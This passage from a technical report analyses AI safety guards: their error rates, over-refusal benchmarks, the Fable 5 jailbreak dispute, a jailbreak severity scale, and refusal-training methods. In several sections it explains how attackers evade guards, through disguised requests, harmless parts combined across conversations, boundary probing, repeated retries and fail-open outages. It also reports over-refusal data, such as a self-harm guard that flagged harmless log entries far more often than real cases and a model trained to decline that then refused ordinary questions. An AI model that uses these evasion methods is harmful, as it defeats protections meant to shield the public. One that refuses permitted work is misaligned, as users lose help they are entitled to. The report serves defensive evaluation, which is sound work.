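| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
| Real cases caught | – | 32 of 89 | 83 of 89 |
| False alarms | – | 74 | 18 |

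Zhang and Ren say that false refusals made the guard almost unusable. Its precision fell sharply on the logs, mainly because self-harm made up only 0.4% of them, compared with about half of the Reddit posts. If the guard had kept its Reddit error rates on the logs, it would have caught about 85 cases and raised about 350 false alarms, for a precision of about 20%. Zhang and Ren blame the difference between the guard's training data and the text it processed in use, but the results only partly support this, since the false positive rate was lower on the logs than on the Reddit posts.

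The fall in recall is a real failure of the guard. To test whether machine-written text was the cause, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The share of self-harm posts that the guard missed rose from 4% to 30%, while the false positive rate hardly changed. The rise in misses may be overstated, because paraphrasing can remove evidence. In one printed example, the paraphrase left out the writer's statement that they felt alone.

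The guard improved a great deal when the developers retrained it with a third, "neutral" category, made up of harmless log entries it had wrongly flagged. These examples came from the same logs as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other data. The retrained guard's precision and recall remained low on two public test sets. Zhang and Ren attribute this partly to wrong labels and a shortage of self-harm cases in those sets.

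The logs were probably also easier to classify than ordinary traffic, because the team kept only texts on which all five labelers agreed. That makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous texts, which a guard is most likely to get wrong.

A benchmark can misrepresent over-blocking in two ways. If half of its examples are harmful, the precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision in a service where almost no requests are harmful. Its harmless examples may also not resemble what people send. For example, training a guard to distinguish despair from teenage small talk does not prepare it for a nurse's question about overdoses.

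### What over-refusal tests measure

Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench address the second problem by using harmless prompts that look harmful. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so false positive rates such as the 78.9% given earlier for WildGuard on OR-Bench are much higher than we would expect on ordinary traffic. These rates are useful for comparing guards, but not for predicting how many users a guard will block.

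Small tests can't confirm very low false positive rates. If a guard flags none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, its true false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless prompts without any being flagged.

Anthropic says that Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model, in tests that cover its usage policy and topics such as child safety. A model with a low average rate across many topics can still block harmless requests very often in one of them. A hospital or a security company would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred requests from its own work.

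### Weighing a wrong block against a miss

The earlier threshold rule, to block when the probability of harm exceeds B / (B + M), requires calibrated scores. A provider can also compare thresholds by their measured error rates. Let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate. As before, M is the damage from missing a harmful request and B the damage from blocking a harmless one. The expected damage per exchange is

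C = π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FB.

The first term is the damage from misses and the second is the damage from wrong blocks. The provider should choose the threshold with the lowest C. Suppose that it can choose between these two, again with 100 harmful exchanges in a million:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 500 |
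| Lower threshold | 99% | 0.38% | 1 | 3,800 |

The lower threshold prevents four misses but adds 3,300 wrong blocks, so it is worth choosing if a miss does more than 825 times as much damage as a wrong block. That ratio seems easy to justify for help with a biological weapon, but not for help with writing a fake product review. If only 10 exchanges in a million were harmful, a miss would have to do more than 8,250 times as much damage as a wrong block.

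Fallback lowers B, as described earlier, but B also varies between users. A student whose chemistry question goes to a weaker model loses little, while a security team responding to an attack may lose hours as the intruder does more damage. Using a single threshold for everyone means treating these two blocks as equally harmful.

Some of the inputs have no good published measurement. Zhang and Ren's logs give a value of π for self-harm on one company's platform, but no comparable figure exists for weapons requests on a large chat service. If 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, reviewers would find only about one in a random sample of 10,000. Recall against real attackers is just as hard to measure, because the provider would have to find the harmful requests that its classifiers missed. Estimates of recall therefore come from test attacks, which may differ from real ones. M is mostly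 a matter of judgment, since it depends on whether the person would have gone on to cause harm and whether they could have found the same help elsewhere.

B is the easiest to measure, and customers can measure it themselves. David Bianco of the security group Cisco Talos calls the burden on defenders a "safety penalty." Antipov reports that Bianco advises security teams to start by recording how often AI tools refuse their legitimate work. If they also recorded how long each refusal delayed them, they could estimate B for their own profession.

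## How guard systems fail under attack

An ordinary user runs into a guard's mistakes by chance, but an attacker searches for them and reuses the prompts that get through. A guard that misses 1% of harmful prompts in a test can therefore miss a much larger share of those sent by one determined attacker.

### Where attackers find gaps

Attackers can disguise a request so that the model understands it but the guard does not. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% under three different disguises. A provider can retrain the guard on known disguises, or block any text the guard can't interpret. The second option would also block harmless text, such as an unusual file that a programmer pastes in.

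Other harm is visible only across several messages. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a person can collect harmless parts in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful, so no single exchange contains anything a guard should block. The person has to know how the parts fit together, which rules out many beginners. A provider that stores traffic, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5, may be able to connect the parts if it can link the conversations.

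Each refusal also reveals something about the guard's boundary. If the boundary were a single number between 0 and 1, and an attacker could test any value, ten yes-or-no answers would locate it to within 0.001, because each answer can halve the remaining range. Real guards classify text on many dimensions, so learning their boundaries takes many more tries. Rate limits, charges for refused requests and account bans make it harder to keep trying.

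An attacker may also want the guard to block harmless traffic. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit a safeguard's false positives to deny service to legitimate users. A stricter threshold makes this easier. Agents are especially exposed because their guards also scan web pages and files that strangers wrote.

### Failing open and failing closed

A guard can also crash, respond too slowly or return output that the surrounding software can't interpret. The system can then either let requests through unchecked (failing open) or block them (failing closed). If the guard is down 0.1% of the time, the system spends almost nine hours a year without protection if it fails open, or out of service if it fails closed. An attacker who can overload the guard can get unchecked access to a system that fails open, or shut other users out of one that fails closed.

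A provider can handle a guard outage differently for different requests. It could block an agent's attempts to delete data, and let a weaker model answer ordinary questions until the guard is working again.

Unusable verdicts can be common even when the guard is running. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models. One of them, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and wrongly cleared 12.5%. The other 37.6% apparently produced no usable verdict. These are the results under each rule:

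| If there is no usable verdict | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Let the prompt through | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Block the prompt | 12.5% | 34.3% |

A few lines of ordinary software thus change the number of harmful prompts this guard misses by a factor of four. Young also found that this guard and one from NVIDIA sometimes generated harmful content instead of classifying the prompt. The user would see that content only if the software passed on the guard's full output.

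### Guard models on unfamiliar prompts

Young's test set had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young reports that all the guards did worse on the new prompts.

However, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard that flags very little gets a much higher accuracy on the public set. The recall columns below, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how each guard judged the ten harmless new prompts.

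| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three guards with the highest public scores did get much worse. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop comes almost entirely from the difference in the mix of prompts.

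Young thinks the strong guards may have seen the public prompts, or similar ones, in training, but can't prove it. The new prompts also came from the study itself and may favor styles of attack that Young expected to work. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Even so, a buyer should not assume that 90% recall on a public benchmark will hold against attackers who write their own prompts.

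### Fixed and random boundaries

If a prompt check always gives the same text the same score, an attacker gains nothing by resending it. But once someone finds a wording that gets through, it works every time, for anyone who uses it, until the provider changes the check. A provider could instead add a small random amount to each score, so that the boundary between blocked and allowed prompts shifts from one request to the next.

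Suppose that 2% of the disguised versions of a harmful request get past a fixed check, and that a random check lets each version through 2% of the time. If the draws are independent, these are the chances of getting past the check at least once:

| What the attacker sends | Fixed check | Random check |
|---|---|---|
| One version, once | 2% | 2% |
| One version, 100 times | 2% | 87% |
| 100 different versions, once each | 87% | 87% |
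| A version that has already worked, once more | 100% | 2% |

A random check is worse against someone who wants a single set of instructions, because that person can keep retrying until one attempt succeeds. It is better against a bypass posted online, which becomes harder to reuse, and against an automated attack that has to get past the guard at hundreds of separate steps.

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents a method for protecting classifiers from attackers who learn through repeated queries. The paper considers a random rule but rejects it because an attacker who knows about the rule can resend the same input until the answer changes. The method instead uses a fixed rule whose output alternates across many narrow bands of the score, so it looks irregular from outside but never changes for the same input.

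A text guard could adjust its score by an amount calculated from the prompt and a secret key. The same prompt would always get the same score, outsiders couldn't predict the adjustment, and a new key would disable some known bypasses. But each small change to the wording would also change the adjustment, so the guard would first have to convert near-identical prompts to a standard form. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that attackers who try repeatedly benefit from both new verdicts and new samples of the model's reply, and that a fixed check removes only the benefit from new verdicts.

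Randomized defenses may be less robust than they appear in tests. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), fixed defenses did much worse once the attacks were tailored to them, while some randomized detectors still withstood more than 60% of attacks. The paper warns that this figure may overstate the detectors' robustness, because random changes make it hard for automated search to find bypasses. Many bypasses probably exist, and a better search might find them.

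An earlier defense, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in the prompt, which can disrupt some machine-generated attack strings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering 10% of such a string could reduce its success rate to below 1%. A harmful request disguised in ordinary sentences would probably still work after a few typos.

### What mathematics rules out

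Several proofs show that certain kinds of guard can't be perfect. How much they matter for a deployed system depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with guards that judge computer programs. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no guard can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. However, the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have, and a guard can still judge many individual programs correctly.

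*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) explains that if no algorithm can decide whether outputs comply with a policy, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The paper advises people who write such policies to assume that whatever enforces them will make errors. A $500 limit on refunds doesn't have this problem, because software can always compare two numbers.

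Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for guards that read only the reply, and this proof holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that:

- the model can encode its reply in any reversible way the user requests;
- the user may know how to decode it, and the guard doesn't know the code;
- an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden.

For any permitted reply x and any forbidden text y, some reversible code turns y into x. Because x could be an encoding of y, the guard would have to forbid x too. The guard must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

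This conclusion doesn't apply to an exchange classifier, which can read the instructions for the code in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave out guards that read the model's internal activations. Their argument about harmless parts still applies to exchange classifiers. Even a system with only two permitted replies can leak a forbidden text at one bit per conversation. A page of 2,000 characters would take about 16,000 conversations, which a provider has a good chance of noticing. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

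*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies limits that come from computing time. Its main theorem is about prompt filters that run much faster than the model, a realistic assumption because providers want to keep costs and delays low. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter has to decide quickly after a shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length.

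The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. In one type, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. For r = 2, t = 5 and n = 35, the solver starts with 2 and squares it five times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time. This gives 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The creator knows that 35 = 5 × 7 and can use this to reduce the exponent from 32 to 8, and 2⁸ also leaves a remainder of 11. The shortcut saves little here, but if t is in the billions it saves nearly all the work. Cryptographers believe that without the primes, nobody can speed up the squaring much, even with many computers.

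Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves time-lock puzzles and follows harmful requests locked inside them. They prove that if secure time-lock puzzles exist and innocent prompts are varied enough, no filter much faster than this model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, much slower filters fail too. They also prove that for any model, there is a modified version and a definition of harm for which no efficient output filter can recognize the harmful replies, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

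The theorems show that such models exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way. The theorems also don't estimate how often an attack would succeed or what resources it would require. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found the underlying weakness in unmodified commercial systems, which were open to attack because of the gap between a light filter and a stronger model.

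The main theorem doesn't rule out a guard as powerful as the model, but running one on all traffic would be expensive. A cascade that starts with a light external filter is still vulnerable. The theorem also doesn't rule out guards that read the model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss the rich information in these activations. An activation probe can use the results of the model's own computation, so it wouldn't have to solve a puzzle that the model had already solved. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would recognize the harm, and the probes described earlier still missed many attacks.

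### Tests of Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic did not expect to block every jailbreak of Fable 5. It aimed to keep most of them narrow, and to make universal ones so slow and expensive to develop that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Anthropic reported these results at launch:

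| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside bug bounty, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside specialists, long agent tasks | No universal jailbreak, but the UK institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test |
| Harmful cyberattack requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Automated attacker with 400 turns, able to restart and rewind | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier public models on mostly simple tasks; no successes so far on more realistic ones |

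The bounty result provides limited reassurance. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every 330 hours. The UK institute's progress suggests that skilled testers might need less time than the bounty's total hours imply.

After the launch, the bug-bounty firm 0DIN made its own count of working jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the firm worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. That is a large improvement, although the suspension in June cut the testing of Fable 5 short. The count doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak allowed.

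### The suspension in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

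Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12, and the two sides describe that day differently. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes. A White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

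At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government gave several reasons for blocking foreign access to the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems. Officials also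 maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. A source cited in Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said another motive was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the rules did not require them to.

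Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases across the industry, and said the government had approved Fable 5's release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Export control experts told Reuters they doubted that the law covered models that customers use remotely.

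Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the cases in Amazon's report. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested could also write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what the bypass could do, because a technique demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Fox Business reported that the technique unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities, but gave no example of a task that weaker models couldn't do.

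Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the remaining cases may yield some information, but not enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Security experts had expected a fix to take weeks and warned that it could not prevent new bypasses, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

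The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Frenkel and Swanson reported that Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and to work with the government on standards for these and future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

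### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no shared way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

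The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works for many targets and types of attack |
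| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

According to Anthropic, the scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, or if it reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

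The June bypass would probably rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's account is right, but would score high on both capability gain and breadth if the officials' account is. The scale wouldn't have settled this disagreement, but it suggests trying the bypass on hard tasks and giving the same tasks to other available models.

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Back then, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Ratings will also fall as freely available models improve, even though an attacker could still do just as much damage with the output.

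The draft may underrate jailbreaks that work only occasionally. It gives an attack a low score for ease of weaponization if it needs many retries, on the grounds that retries take human effort. But software can resend a prompt automatically, so a jailbreak that works once in 100 tries may take little more effort than one that works immediately.

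## Trained refusal and separate checks compared

Large providers generally use both trained refusal and separate checks, so the practical question is which one to improve. OpenAI mainly strengthened the checks around the model for GPT-5.6, then put more work into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra.

### Changing what the system refuses

The published cases took longer than the few days that retraining a small classifier might take. Anthropic deployed its new classifier for the June bypass within three weeks, and the biology update took several weeks.

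Changing trained refusal is more likely to have side effects than changing a separate check, because the same weights produce every answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a small model on about 2,000 examples of declining questions about events too recent for it to know. The model then also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of training examples with similar questions that it should answer prevented this. A bad classifier update can block harmless questions too, but the provider can undo it by restoring the old version.

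Trained refusal can change quickly. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of that model with its biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on October 30 and received updated configurations a week later. An updated version refused every request. The versions SecureBio tested shared an underlying checkpoint, so the fix may not have required retraining the whole model.

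Researchers are also trying to train refusals directly from a written policy. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, first have a strong language model write requests that would violate the policy. The model they want to train then answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. For each request, the software computes

score = (average log-probability of the answer without the policy) − (average log-probability of the answer with it),

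where both averages are per token and come from the model without the policy. If they are −0.4 and −2.1, the score is 1.7, which means that the policy changes the model's behavior a lot. If they are −0.5 and −0.6, the score is only 0.1, and the request has little to teach. Training uses the requests with the highest scores. The model writes answers without the policy, and training moves its token probabilities toward those it would have with the policy.

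These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Version | Harmful replies, average of four tests | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

PolicyAlign did better than the prompt on both measures but doubled the share of harmless prompts refused, from 5.6% to 11.2%. The study's models had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The provider of a much larger model would also have to retest it after each update, since any of its answers could have changed.

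Separate checks are easier to adjust and audit than trained refusal. A provider can move a classifier's threshold, and an auditor can compare the classifier's logged scores with later decisions. Trained refusal has no threshold or score by default. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to high-risk accounts, under which Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe replies in biology. This gives Astra a second setting, but two settings allow much coarser adjustment than a threshold does.

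A provider can turn off a classifier for a vetted user, but this does not help if the model itself has learned to refuse the user's requests. The provider then has to supply a more permissive model or train the model to recognize authorized use.

### Context and control of the weights

One advantage of trained refusal is that the model reads the whole conversation and can reason about it at length before it replies. Separate checks can read the same text, but the lightweight ones, except for activation probes, have much less computation to draw on.

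Context matters most when no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent becomes clear only gradually, and found that it did significantly better than earlier models. OpenAI also tested it with "safety context", a separate safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. The model would not otherwise see those signs, so here the safeguard has more context than the model does.

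Trained refusal also stays with the weights. If someone downloads an open model or steals a closed one, the model will still refuse many harmful requests, even without the provider's classifiers.

Further training can remove trained refusal, however. Jain and colleagues list fine-tuning as one way to override a model's restrictions. They also cite Arditi and colleagues, who found that erasing a single direction in a model's activations made it consistently answer harmful requests. Trained refusal therefore hinders someone who runs the model files as they are, but it is a weak defense against someone with the skill to modify them.

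### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model can also give part of an answer, as OpenAI has trained its models to do since GPT-5, using a method called safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with training a model to either comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3, which was trained that way, was given two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

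GPT-5 declined the neutral request for the specifications. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. A licensed technician could use that help, but it would not give someone planning an attack the missing numbers.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to consult a written policy and choose one of three responses: a full answer, a general answer without practical details, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model samples answers, and two reward models score each one from 0 to 1. The reward is

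r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a useful alternative. For a question with both legitimate and harmful uses, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
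| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training therefore favors the general explanation. But an answer with slightly too much detail might score 0.8 on both measures, and multiplying them would give it a reward of 0.64, more than the fully safe answer gets. The method therefore depends on the safety score dropping steeply enough when an answer includes too much detail.

OpenAI also changed the policy itself. Under the old rules, the model refused any prompt that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. The new rules base refusal on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms. The request still matters, because the model should refuse to give even general information if the user says they want to hurt someone.

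Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, and found that safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but some of that difference could come from its greater general ability.

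Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

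The human reviewers' preference is better evidence that people find the answers useful than the automated helpfulness scores are. Safe-completion training raised those scores on malicious prompts by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. But the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives 3, so a model that learns to add such material automatically scores higher.

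A yes-or-no gate cannot produce this kind of answer, because it can only block the pyrotechnics question or let it through. Moving the threshold only changes which happens. Passing the question to a weaker model doesn't solve the problem unless that model also leaves out the dangerous details. A gate can even prevent a safe completion by blocking the prompt before the model writes anything. A check on the response fits better with this training, because it can let a general answer through and stop one with dangerous details.

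Safe completion also has drawbacks. The amount of detail in an answer can vary between runs, just as the decision to refuse can. Partial answers are harder to grade than refusals, and a persistent user might combine several of them into something harmful.

### What Astra's refusal rate measures

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence interval for Astra is 88.4% to 94.4%. OpenAI ran the same kind of test in other areas:

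| Jailbreak test | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate risk | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe risk | 48.3% | 98.3% |

These are large improvements, and they come from the model alone, since OpenAI turned off the production classifiers. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol are so low partly because other AI models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. The same model responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in a different evaluation, which drew on production data, red-teaming and synthetic prompts.

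Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. Those prompts test whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks, but the 91.5% figure combines both halves. If all the failures were on the unfamiliar half, Astra would have failed on 17% of those prompts.

The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

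A jailbreak test also doesn't penalize a model for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and handles harmful requests more safely. In biology, however, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

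SecureBio tested the complete system, with the classifiers on, and found a similar trade-off. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Vague answers without real substance count as refusals in these results.

### When both layers fail

For an attack to succeed, it has to get past both the model's refusals and the separate checks. Suppose that 8.5% of attacks get past the model, as in Astra's cybersecurity test, and that a classifier misses 5% of all attacks. The 5% is an assumption. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share that gets past both is

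0.085 × 0.05 = 0.00425, or about 0.4%.

If the errors overlap completely, every attack that the classifier misses also gets past the model, and the share is 5%. In general, the share depends on how many of the attacks that beat the model also get past the classifier:

| Classifier's miss rate on attacks that beat the model | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.4% |
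| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 3.4% |
| 59% (complete overlap) | 5.0% |

An attacker who keeps trying new attacks would need about 235 on average with independent errors, but only 20 with complete overlap.

The benefit of improving the model also depends on how much its errors overlap with the classifier's. If the errors are independent, raising the model's refusal rate from 59% to 91.5% would cut the share of successful attacks from about 2.1% to 0.4%. If they overlap completely, the share would stay at 5%, because every attack that the classifier misses would still get past the improved model.

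For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks. That is a sensible aim, but OpenAI has not published how many attacks get past each layer alone and how many get past both.

Two results from other tests suggest that classifiers can stop much of what trained refusal misses. When Anthropic added its classifiers in 2025, the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers missed only about 5% of the attacks that beat the model. In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the early version without classifiers rarely refused the task, but every version with production safeguards refused it.

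Real attackers may find more overlap than these tests did. Disguising the purpose of a request can mislead both layers, especially if both were trained on similar examples. Attackers also select for overlap by discarding the prompts that either layer stops and building on the ones that get through. A provider could measure the overlap by running each attack against the model and the classifier separately. Logs from the complete system are not enough, since a block at one stage does not show whether the next stage would also have caught the attack.

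### A guard that gives advice

Some designs combine a separate check with the model's judgment. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, GuardAdvisor, that labels each prompt "harmful" or "harmless" and gives a short explanation. If the label is "harmful", the software puts the explanation in front of the prompt and the main model answers using both, so the guard never blocks anything itself.

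GuardAdvisor can also give advice on harmless prompts. If a user asks for live weather data that the model can't access, GuardAdvisor warns the model not to make up a forecast. If a prompt is full of typos, it explains that they are only noise.

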